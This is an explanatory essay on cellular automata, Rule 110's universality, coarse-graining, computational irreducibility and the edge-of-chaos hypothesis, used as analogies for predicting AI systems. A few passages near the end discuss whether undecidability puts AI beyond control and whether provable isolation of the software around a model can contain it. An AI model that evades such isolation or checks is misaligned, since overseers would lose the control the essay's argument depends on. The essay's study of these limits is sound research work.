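# Simplified simulations of emergence as tools for studying AI systems

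## Cellular automata, self-organisation and the meanings of emergence

Simplified simulations of emergence are computer models in which many simple parts follow a few fixed rules and produce large-scale patterns that the rules do not specify. The best-known examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that switch between a few states in discrete steps. Others imitate flocks of birds, sandpiles or crowds. Physicists and biologists have worked with such models for decades. Researchers now also use them to think about artificial intelligence, because large neural networks and groups of AI agents sometimes behave in ways their builders did not plan, and are too big and expensive to experiment on freely. People disagree about how much a cellular automaton can teach us about a language model, and the answer depends on what the two have in common.

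### Cellular automata and flocks

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, all the cells update together by one fixed rule that depends only on the states of nearby cells. The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first one, with 29 states per cell, on a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, while looking for a system that could copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* lists four choices that define almost any automaton: the shape of the grid, the set of states, the neighbourhood of cells that count as nearby, and the rule that sets a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood.

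Most of the research on simple rules concerns the elementary cellular automaton. Its cells lie on a line and have two states, 0 and 1, and a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells with two states each allow 2³ = 8 neighbourhoods. A rule table lists the next state for every one of them, and since each of the eight entries can be 0 or 1, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 110 has this table:

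| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs 01101110 make 110 in decimal, hence the name.

A few steps are easy to work by hand. Take eight cells in a ring, so that the last cell is next to the first, and start with a single 1: 00010000. The cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, for which the table gives 1. The 1 itself has the neighbourhood 010, so it stays 1. The cell to its right has 100, which gives 0, and every other cell has 000 and stays 0. The next row is therefore 00110000, and the same procedure gives the rows after it:

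- Start: 00010000
- Step 1: 00110000
- Step 2: 01110000
- Step 3: 11010000
- Step 4: 11110001

A gap opens at step 3 because the rule turns the middle of three 1s into a 0. By step 4 the pattern has spread leftwards around the ring to the last cell. On a long line, the rule's eight entries produce small shapes that travel, collide and survive. They do this regularly enough that Matthew Cook could prove the rule can perform any computation a digital computer can.

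Wolfram ran the rules from random starting rows and sorted them into four classes by how the resulting patterns looked. Under class 1 rules, such as Rule 254, all cells soon reach the same state. Class 2 rules, such as Rule 108, settle into stable or repeating patterns. Class 3 rules, such as Rule 30, keep producing rows that look random. Class 4 rules, such as Rule 110, produce local structures that move about and interact, sometimes for a very long time. The scheme is qualitative, and Wolfram acknowledged that some rules show features of more than one class.

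The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, is a two-dimensional automaton on a square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, cycles through four shapes and ends each cycle one cell further along the diagonal. It seems to move across the grid, although the cells themselves stay in place and the rule contains nothing about movement.

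Cellular automata belong to a wider family of self-organising systems, in which large-scale order arises from local interactions without a central controller. Flocking is the textbook example outside cellular automata. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) simulated birds, or "boids", that each followed three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. No boid led and no script set the group's path, yet the boids moved as a flock. Reynolds admitted that the simulation's validity was "difficult to measure objectively", though it agreed with some statistics on real flocks and viewers recognised the flocking at once. A simulation can reproduce the look of a collective behaviour and still have the mechanism partly wrong. Reynolds noted that the computation in his program grew with the square of the number of boids,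 whereas schools of herring can contain millions of fish with no sign that any fish is overloaded, so real animals must use a method that needs less computation.

### How a language model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers in which an operation called attention combines information from earlier positions in the text.

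The parameters start out random, and so do the predictions. In each step of training, a program feeds the network a passage of real text and scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions.

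No one writes rules of grammar or a method for addition into the model. If the finished model can add, it is because parameter settings that help with addition also lowered the loss. Developers have kept increasing the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation because the average loss falls fairly smoothly with scale. Particular skills have not always improved as smoothly, which is how the word "emergence" entered the discussion of language models.

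### Three meanings of emergence

The word "emergence" already had a long history in philosophy and physics, and people who study complex systems use it differently from people who train language models. Much confusion comes from shifting from one meaning to another.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale fact about a system whose parts follow a known rule weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, meaning by working through the steps one after another. Bedau's example is whether the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, grows for ever. Some patterns do, such as a "glider gun", which emits new gliders without end. The R pentomino throws off debris and gliders in all directions, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether it stops growing is to let it run. It settles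 down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau insisted that the definition depends on which derivations exist, not on human ignorance. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. He also distinguished weak emergence from "strong" emergence, the doctrine that a whole can have powers over its parts that do not come from the parts' activity. He thought that doctrine "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. Weak emergence avoids this mystery and leaves room for modest laws. For example, running the Game of Life from many random starting grids and counting how many soon produce a glider gives a statistical law that nobody could have found by inspecting the rule.

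This sense of emergence is so broad that it is difficult to apply usefully to AI. The only known general way to find a language model's reply to a prompt is to compute it, so most of what a model does, both intended and unintended, would probably count as weakly emergent.

A different meaning goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different". In this sense, a system shows emergence when a new, shorter description can predict it without reference to its parts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids as an example. A full account of a fluid would track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a handful of bulk quantities. Replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables is called coarse-graining. On this view, a claim of emergence must at least supply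 a coarse-graining that still predicts the system, but it doesn't require any sudden change.

A system can be emergent in the coarse-grained sense but not in Bedau's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an automaton that James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell found in 1995 by a computer search modelled on evolution. Its task was to decide whether a row of cells holds more black or more white, and to show the answer by turning every cell that colour. No cell can count the row, and no automaton solves the task for every starting row, but this one does fairly well. Regions of uniform texture form and spread, and the boundaries between them behave like particles that carry signals and react when they meet. With a table of those reactions, researchers could predict the automaton's answer without simulating the cells. This makes it a good example of coarse-grained emergence, but the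 same shortcut rules it out under Bedau's definition.

Finding the shorter description may itself take a good deal of simulation. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports that, in the Game of Life, simple models based on large-scale averages predict large-scale behaviour well once they are fitted to simulation data, but a model that derives the averages from the cell rules fails badly. Knowing the rule completely therefore doesn't guarantee that one can derive a good coarse-grained description from it, even where one exists. Coarse descriptions also have exceptions, whereas the underlying rule has none. For example, one can predict at a glance that the pattern called an "eater" will absorb a glider that runs into it, but stray debris can prevent this.

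Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously as some controlling quantity varies, as at a phase transition, and the new organisation permits a new description.
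3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system arrives at new building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: capabilities that arose from one task serve for different ones.

Scaling and criticality can occur in a magnet or a plain automaton. Compression, novel bases and generalisation make most sense for a system that, unlike most automata, represents something and has tasks to perform. A simulation of simple cells is therefore directly relevant to only part of the list. Krakauer and colleagues offer a possible case of compression in a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, inside which researchers found a representation of the board. They add that another study interpreted the transformer's internals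 as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the representation drives the model's predictions.

In the literature on language models, "emergence" usually means that an ability appears abruptly as models get bigger. The usage comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolation from the small ones would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the way the answers are scored. Some authors use the word even more loosely, for anything a model can do that nobody explicitly trained it to do.

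Krakauer and colleagues object that a jump in a test score is not evidence of a new internal organisation. A computer program that lacks its final control loop does not work, and adding the loop makes its performance jump, but that jump has nothing to do with emergence. They would use the word only when someone has looked inside the network and identified the coarse-grained variables that produce the behaviour. This is persuasive as a point about terminology, and it is sensible to keep "emergence" for large-scale behaviour that one can describe without tracking the parts, and to call a jump in performance a sudden ability. Sudden abilities are just as important under that name, because a developer who trains a larger model and gets a dangerous skill that smaller models showed no sign of has a serious problem, whatever has happened to the internal variables.

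### Why researchers use simulations, and the abstraction gap

Toy systems are attractive mostly for practical reasons. An automaton's rule is known in full, so if a researcher claims that some pattern follows from the rule, or that a neural network has learned it, anyone can check. There are only 256 elementary automata, and a laptop can run them all. Each run takes almost no computing power, and the same starting state always gives the same result. Large language models are harder to study in all these respects. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, the models' training data and the internal mechanisms behind a given skill are typically unknown, and few organisations could afford to repeat a pretraining run just to see the effect of changing one setting.

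Simulations also allow interventions that no biologist could carry out on a wild species. Bedau describes experiments on a model by Norman Packard in which agents search a grid for resources. Genes determine how the agents respond to their surroundings, and these genes mutate when the agents reproduce. Bedau and a colleague gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. Over tens of thousands of steps, natural selection drove the rates down to between about 0.001 and 0.01, while in control runs without selection on that gene they drifted randomly. Bedau's explanation was that the population needs enough mutation to try new strategies but not so much that it loses the good ones it has. To test this, the researchers scrambled every behavioural gene of every living agent at step 333,333. If the explanation was right, selection should then favour more mutation, because the population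 had no good strategies left to lose. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell back as the agents became efficient again.

Although simulations are easy to experiment on, the findings are of little use if they hold only inside the simulation. A simulation's target system is the real system it is meant to teach us about. The abstraction gap is the set of differences between the two that could make a conclusion true of the simulation but false of the target. The gap is manageable for some targets because modellers have well-established correspondence rules, which translate features of the target into the specification of an automaton. In the standard example, automata whose local rules respect the conservation laws of physics can reproduce the bulk behaviour of a continuous fluid. Automata have been less successful with brains. Wolfram took them up partly in the hope of modelling neural networks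 like those in the brain, but found them poor at it.

A typical automaton and a language model differ in four main ways. One is where the rule comes from. A person picks an automaton's rule, or takes it from a numbered list, and it never changes. Training produces a language model's function through very many small adjustments towards a goal. That function also usually stays fixed while people use the model, so the difference lies in its history. This history matters for any argument about which behaviours are likely, because a survey of all 256 elementary rules shows what rules do in general, whereas training selects a very unusual function out of an immense number.

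Another difference is that the cells of an ordinary automaton are identical and follow the same table, whereas training tunes each parameter of a neural network individually. Krakauer and colleagues think this is why claims of emergence are harder to establish for neural networks than in physics. They call emergence from simple, near-identical parts "knowledge-out" and emergence in systems that absorb structure from their surroundings "knowledge-in". The contrast is partial, because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, much as an automaton applies one table at every cell.

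Automata and transformers also differ in how far influence can spread in one step. In an elementary automaton, a change to one cell can affect only that cell and its immediate neighbours at the next step, so after *t* steps the effects cover at most 2*t* + 1 cells. This limit provably holds for all 256 rules. It does not hold for a transformer, because a single layer of attention can carry information from the first token of a document to the thousandth. Results about automata that depend on influence spreading slowly from neighbour to neighbour therefore do not carry over to transformers.

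The last difference is data. An automaton's only input is a starting row, so any order that appears must come from that row and the rule. A language model is trained on a vast body of human writing, including arguments, stories and worked sums, and a capability that looks as if it arose spontaneously may be a compressed copy of something in the text. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that claims of emergence in language models become weaker the more information about the world language already contains.

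Researchers can narrow some of these differences by building more complex automata. Some versions have random updates, cells that follow different rules, or cells that update at different times. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the rule table, and researchers can train its weights or draw them at random. Each addition makes the simulation a little more like a learned system, but also less simple and therefore harder to study.

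## What can be proved about systems with simple rules

An automaton with a fixed rule table is simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about. The most famous proofs show that some very simple rules can carry out any computation, and that no general method can therefore answer certain questions about their long-run behaviour. Other exact results show that a coarse description of an automaton can be predictable even when its individual cells are not. These results count against concluding from the famous proofs that AI systems, which are far more complicated, must be beyond prediction and control.

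### Universal computation

Alan Turing's model of a computer, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time. An automaton is universal if it can do the same. Using it as a computer means translating a program and its input into a starting row, running the rule, and translating a later row into an answer.

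The claim is meaningful only if the translation is simple. Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is, but it could "compute" anything if the person preparing the starting row first solved the problem and wrote the answer into the cells. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) therefore require the encoding and decoding to be easier than the computation attributed to the automaton. They showed that Rule 110 meets this standard, which nobody had checked before. Both the translation time and the slowdown compared with an ordinary Turing machine grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

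Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal. Cook (2004), in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, proved it by showing that the rule can imitate a cyclic tag system, a minimal kind of computer that can itself imitate any Turing machine. A cyclic tag system has a tape of 0s and 1s and a list of short strings called appendants, which it uses in order, over and over. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the current appendant to the end of the tape, and if it was a 0, it adds nothing. With the appendants 11 and 01 and a single 1 on the tape, the tape changes like this:

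1 → 11 → 101 → 0111 → 111 → 1111

Cook built this machine out of gliders, the small travelling shapes that Rule 110 produces. Groups of gliders represent the symbols. Wolfram Science's *the rule 110 cellular automaton* shows two such groups, which contain the same four structures and differ only in the spacing between them. Other groups carry the appendants towards the tape. When an appendant arrives, the collisions let it through if the front symbol is a 1 and destroy it if the symbol is a 0.

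This works only if the gliders start in exactly the right places. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), Cook gave a procedure for converting a Turing machine into a tag system, then into a cyclic tag system, and finally into a row of cells. The row has the tape in the middle and carefully spaced gliders repeating without end on both sides. A random row almost never has this arrangement, so we can infer little from Rule 110's universality about how the rule usually behaves.

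The Game of Life is universal too, and John Conway's 1982 proof uses a finite pattern on an otherwise empty grid. According to ConwayLife's *Universal computer*, this pattern combines glider logic with a "sliding block" memory. In glider logic, a glider that arrives at an agreed moment means 1 and a missing glider means 0. Two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other, so if a steady stream of gliders crosses a signal, a glider from the stream gets through only where the signal had a gap. This swaps the signal's 0s and 1s. The memory stores a number as the position of a small block, which gliders can push or pull.

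*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neural network, SEAD, that learned to predict the next row of Rule 110 without error, and concludes that SEAD's architecture can in principle execute any algorithm. This is true if the network has all eight entries of the rule's table right and can work on a row of any length, but it would be equally true of a printed copy of the table. It doesn't show that the network can find a useful program or learn one from examples.

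### A universal rule from three trivial ones

Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, showed that the individual rules can be even simpler than Rule 110 if different cells follow different ones. When every cell follows Rule 36, the system settles into a frozen or oscillating pattern, and the same is true of Rule 37 and Rule 5. Noronha assigned the three rules to successive cells in the repeating order 36, 37, 5, with each cell keeping its rule throughout. Each block of three cells represents one cell of Rule 110, with 100 for a 0 and 000 for a 1. Three steps of the mixture then reproduce one step of Rule 110.

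A row that represents nothing but 1s is the easiest case to work through:

- Start: 000 000 000
- Step 1: 011 011 011
- Step 2: 100 100 100
- Step 3: 100 100 100

The last row represents only 0s, which is correct because Rule 110 turns a 1 between two 1s into a 0. The other neighbourhoods also match Rule 110, so the mixture is universal too.

Rule 110 treats left and right differently, since it turns the neighbourhood 001 into a 1 but 100 into a 0. None of the three component rules makes this distinction. It comes from their order along the row, which is different from left to right than from right to left. Two such rules in alternation would have the same order in both directions, so the simplest arrangement that works needs three. Inspecting the rules one at a time would give no hint of what they do together. Although the component rules are simple, describing the mixture takes more information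 than describing Rule 110.

Noronha also tried random starting rows on rings of length 256 or more, and between 91 and 100 per cent of the runs eventually settled into imitating Rule 110 everywhere. These runs did not perform any particular computation, which would also require Cook's prepared arrangement. Random errors disrupt the imitation, and Noronha's estimate of the tolerable error rate falls with the square of the number of blocks. By that estimate, 1,000 blocks would stay free of faults only if fewer than about 1.6 cells in ten million flipped at each step.

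### Undecidability and computational irreducibility

A universal system has the same limits as a computer, as well as the same power. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then does the opposite of what the predictor predicts: it runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist. A question that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case is called undecidable.

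Cook's construction translates the question of whether a program ever stops into whether a certain pattern ever appears in a row of Rule 110. An algorithm that answered all such questions about Rule 110 would solve Turing's halting problem, so no such algorithm exists, even though all eight entries of the rule's table are known.

Undecidability concerns questions without a time limit, whereas anyone can find the row after a million steps by running the rule a million times. Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method is much faster than running it step by step. This idea is hard to define exactly. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) rejects the definition that nobody can reach step *n* without going through every earlier step, because it doesn't cover methods that follow almost the same steps. For example, a cell's state two steps ahead depends on five cells, so a table with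 32 entries lets a program skip every second row of any elementary automaton, but the program still has to compute the other rows. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, count a process as irreducible only if every method has to follow approximately the same path, and they prove that no computation of such a process can be faster than simulating it.

Very few systems have been proved irreducible. There is strong evidence that Rule 110 is irreducible, even over finite times. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is "P-complete". If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 much faster than running it step by step, they could also greatly speed up every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. For rules such as Rule 30, the evidence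 for irreducibility is mostly that the output looks random and nobody has found a shortcut.

### Predicting a coarse description

Rule 90 shows why a random appearance is weak evidence. A cell's next state under Rule 90 is the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2, so it becomes 1 if exactly one neighbour is 1, and otherwise 0. From a random starting row, the output looks random too. Write *a*(*i*, *t*) for the state of cell *i* at step *t*. Then, modulo 2,

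*a*(*i*, *t* + 1) = *a*(*i* − 1, *t*) + *a*(*i* + 1, *t*).

Applying the rule a second time gives

*a*(*i*, *t* + 2) = *a*(*i* − 2, *t*) + *a*(*i*, *t*) + *a*(*i*, *t*) + *a*(*i* + 2, *t*) = *a*(*i* − 2, *t*) + *a*(*i* + 2, *t*).

Cell *i* appears twice and cancels, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are both 0 modulo 2. After two steps, each cell is therefore the sum, modulo 2, of the original cells two places to its left and right. If we keep only every second cell and every second step, the remaining cells follow Rule 90 exactly.

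A ring of eight cells gives a quick check:

- Start: 11010000
- Step 1: 11001001
- Step 2: 01110111

The first, third, fifth and seventh cells go from 1000 to 0101 over the two steps. One step of Rule 90 on a ring of four cells also turns 1000 into 0101.

The same argument works again on the thinned-out row, so after 4, 8 or 1,024 steps each cell is the sum of the two cells that many places away in the starting row. Finding one cell after 1,024 steps on a long row therefore takes a single addition, while working through the rule step by step would take more than a million cell updates.

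Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such maps among all 256 elementary rules. Let *A* be the original rule, *B* a coarse rule, and *P* a map that replaces each block of *N* cells by one value. The map is a valid coarse-graining if, for every starting row *a*,

*P*(*A* applied *T* times to *a*) = *B* applied once to *P*(*a*).

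Running the fine rule for *T* steps and then coarse-graining must give the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If this always holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number. In their construction *T* equals *N*, so with blocks of three cells, one coarse step covers three fine steps. The match has to be exact for every starting row, which is much stricter than scientists usually require of an approximate model.

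To test a map, Israeli and Goldenfeld worked out what every possible set of three neighbouring blocks turns into after *N* steps. A map fails if it gives two sets the same coarse values at the start but different ones after *N* steps, because the coarse rule would then need two outputs for the same neighbourhood. Their follow-up paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), describes two searches. In one, they tried every map from blocks to the values 0 and 1, of which there are 65,534 for blocks of four cells and over 4 billion for blocks of five. In the other, they merged two block states and then made whatever further mergers were needed to pass the test.

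They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later searched blocks of up to seven cells with a program that builds a map one value at a time and abandons it at the first contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules but none for those 16, though nobody has proved that none exists.

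Some of these maps are informative. Rule 146, for example, produces random-looking patterns and may be irreducible. If each block of three cells is marked 1 when all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise, the marks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Long solid runs of 1s in Rule 146 therefore shrink from both ends at a predictable rate, regardless of the surrounding cells.

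Other maps tell us almost nothing. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If a map marks that string as 1 and every other block of five cells as 0, all the marks are 0 after one coarse step. This map counts as a predictable coarse-graining of a universal automaton, but it predicts only that one string will be absent. *Prediction* (2010) claims too much when it cites the result as showing that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable. Many of the maps that Song and Grochow added are of this kind, so the total of 240 overstates how many rules have a useful coarse description.

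Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged this problem and found a better example in a 14-state universal automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate every other automaton. They filled in the entries that the design leaves open in the rule table so that the cell stays unchanged. The result has a coarse version with four states in which no cell ever changes. This version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. A universal system can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

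### Does irreducibility put AI beyond prediction?

Wolfram proposed that most class 3 and class 4 automata are irreducible and that irreducible systems are common in nature, which would explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. His broader Principle of Computational Equivalence, as quoted in Coleman's student project on Wolfram's work, holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication". Wolfram made these claims about nature and simple programs, but they are easy to extend to AI.

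The strongest version of the argument starts from the facts that a table with eight entries is enough for universality and that an AI agent that can write and run programs can carry out any computation its time and memory allow. Suppose a checker could tell, for every AI program, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. If we added that action as the last instruction of a harmless program, the checker could tell us whether the original program ever stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist, however much researchers learn about AI. If the AI system is also irreducible, the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run, and by then the harm may be done.

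The proof about the checker is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every possible program. Developers might still be able to establish what one particular system will do, and a regulator could refuse to approve any system for which they can't. A stronger conclusion would require a claim about typical systems, such as the claim in *Prediction* that a dynamical system drawn at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments instead suggest, but do not prove, that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. Neither claim settles much about AI, because training does not pick systems at random, whether they are transformers or the arrays of automaton rules that Wolfram has since trained.

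Undecidability also depends on unlimited space and time. A ring of *n* cells has only 2ⁿ possible rows, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. In *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026), eight starting rows of Rule 110 on a ring of 11 cells had all entered cycles of 7 or 110 steps by step 12. In principle, running a finite system until it repeats can answer any question about it. This is often impractical, because even a ring of 300 cells has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

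Irreducibility is less of an obstacle for language models than it sounds. Computing a reply takes a limited amount of work, so developers can find out how a model answers a given prompt by running it in a test, before anyone acts on the answer. But they can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Testers have to generalise from the prompts they tried to the ones they didn't, and they would have the same trouble with a reducible function that contained one hidden exception. AI agents are harder to test because they also deal with people and software whose reactions a test can't fully reproduce.

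Most questions about the safety of an AI system are coarse. A regulator wants to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and the exact wording of its replies hardly matters. Fluid dynamics is an encouraging precedent because it predicts how air flows even though, as *Prediction* notes, the path of a single air molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Krakauer and colleagues point out that good coarse descriptions also provide "levers for control and design".

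Even a coarse question can be undecidable. An example is whether a given pattern will ever appear in Rule 110, a question that leaves out nearly everything about a row. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the rule determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that the observer can only choose among those. The descriptions that work for a language model may not include the ones a regulator cares about. Average loss, for instance, is coarse and predictable, but we can't tell from it which dangerous skills a model will have. Researchers on causal abstraction are looking for more useful descriptions by testing whether a simpler model captures the steps inside a neural network.

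Some systems can also be controlled without being predicted. Cotler and colleagues constructed an automaton that is universal but provably cannot support self-replicating patterns, beyond trivial copying. Many Turing machines can work along the same row. Each marks the cells it has visited, and halts at once if it meets another machine or reaches a cell that another has marked. The machines therefore cannot pass information to one another, which self-replication would require. Each can still run any program, and no general method can determine whether a given machine will ever halt, but the proof rules out nontrivial self-replication for all of them.

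This is a counterexample to the claim that a system with undecidable behaviour cannot be controlled. The guarantee comes from a rule that people designed for the purpose, and a trained network contains no such rule. Developers can, however, design the software around the network and prove limits on what that software lets the network read, write and send. Such a proof protects people only if the real system is as isolated as the proof assumes.

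## The claim that computation works best between order and chaos

The proof that Rule 110 can run any program doesn't explain why some rules can compute while others only freeze or produce noise. Around 1990, several researchers proposed that the rules that can compute lie in a narrow zone between orderly and chaotic ones, known as the "edge of chaos". AI papers still draw on this idea, although the main experiment supporting it did not hold up.

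### Langton's λ

A computer has to store, move and change information. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Chris Langton (1990) argued that physical systems support all three best near a phase transition. In a cellular automaton that soon freezes, information stays where it is and never interacts. In a chaotic one, every small disturbance spreads and garbles what the cells had stored. Between these extremes, patterns can last a long time and still affect distant cells.

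To find this zone, Langton ordered the rules by a number he called λ (lambda). One state counts as "quiescent", and λ is the fraction of entries in the rule table that give any other state. For a two-state automaton with 0 as the quiescent state, λ is the fraction of entries that give 1. Five of Rule 110's eight entries give 1, so its λ is 5/8.

Langton drew rules at random at successive values of λ and ran them from random starting states. As λ rose from 0, the average rule's behavior went from freezing to repeating to long-lived complicated patterns to chaos. These are Wolfram's classes 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order. Langton compared the change to the transition between a solid and a fluid. Two-state automata have two transition regions, one on each side of λ = 1/2, because swapping 0s and 1s throughout turns a rule with a given λ into an equivalent rule with 1 − λ.

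Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, pointed out that Langton's averages changed gradually, whereas a true phase transition would show a sharp change. They also noted that the behavior of individual rules with the same intermediate λ varied widely.

Langton did not expect λ to work for small families of rules, and it fails for the elementary automata. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cellular Automata and Heterogeneous Topology Networks* (Glover, Jahren and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 of the 88 essentially different elementary rules at λ = 4/8, including Rule 204, which never changes a cell, and Rule 30, whose output looks random.

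### Packard's experiment

Langton's samples linked λ to behaviour but not to computation, because the sampled rules had no task to perform. Norman Packard had given rules a task in an experiment published in 1988. In this density task, which Crutchfield and Mitchell later used too, every cell must end up in the state that most cells had at the start. The number of cells is odd to prevent ties.

Packard used two-state automata of radius 3, in which each cell's next state depends on itself and three neighbours on either side. Seven cells allow 2⁷ = 128 neighbourhoods, so a rule table has 128 entries and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. Under the obvious rule, each cell adopts the majority state in its neighbourhood. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested this rule in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* and measured a success rate of zero.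 The rule produces solid blocks of 1s and 0s, and the borders between them then stay fixed.

Packard first located the transition regions by measuring how fast a small difference between two rows spreads. The average speed was zero at very low and very high λ and greatest in the middle. It rose around λ = 0.25 and fell around λ = 0.80.

He then searched for good rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. He spread the first population of rules evenly over all values of λ. In each generation, the program ran every rule on many random starting rows and ranked the rules by the fraction of cells that ended in the correct state. It deleted the worst rules and replaced them with offspring of the rest. To make offspring, it cut two parents' tables at the same random point, exchanged the pieces, and occasionally flipped an entry.

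After 100 generations, most of the rules had λ values near 0.23 or 0.83, close to the two transition regions. Packard concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos.

### The 1993 re-examination

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they repeated the experiment with values they considered reasonable. Each population had 100 rules, whose λ values were again spread evenly at the start. To measure a rule's fitness, they ran it on 300 random starting rows on a ring of 149 cells. The proportion of 1s in these rows was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and exactly half the rows had a majority of 1s. After about 320 steps, they recorded the fraction of cells in the correct state, then averaged it over the 300 rows. For example, if a row started with a majority of 1s and the rule turned 90 per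 cent of the cells to 1, it scored 0.9 for that row. The best 50 rules survived unchanged, and 50 offspring replaced the others.

In each of 30 runs of 100 generations, the rules gathered around either λ = 0.43 or λ = 0.57. A shorter companion paper, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber's *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, reports that about 66 per cent of Packard's final rules lay in the transition regions, compared with only five of the 3,000 rules in the new experiment.

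The best evolved rules had a fitness of about 0.95. The GKL rule, which Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had published in 1978, scored about 0.98. Extending 16 of the runs to 300 generations did not close the gap. On longer rings, the evolved rules did much worse, while the GKL rule kept its score.

Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's rules had clustered where they did. They suspected a part of his program that penalised rules too similar to existing ones, but adding a similar penalty to their own program made little difference to where the rules gathered. They learned from Packard that his program had regularly added new random rules and had mutated rules much more often than theirs, either of which might have kept the population from converging near 1/2. They concluded that the clustering was probably an artefact of his particular genetic algorithm. Packard's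 paper had not reported how well the rules in each region performed the task.

### Why the task favours λ near 1/2

The density task treats 0s and 1s alike, but a rule with λ below 1/2 does not, because more of its entries give 0 than 1. On some rows with a majority of 1s, such a rule will reduce the number of 1s. If that leaves fewer than half the cells as 1s, the automaton will probably give the wrong answer. Rules with λ above 1/2 have the same problem on some rows with a majority of 0s.

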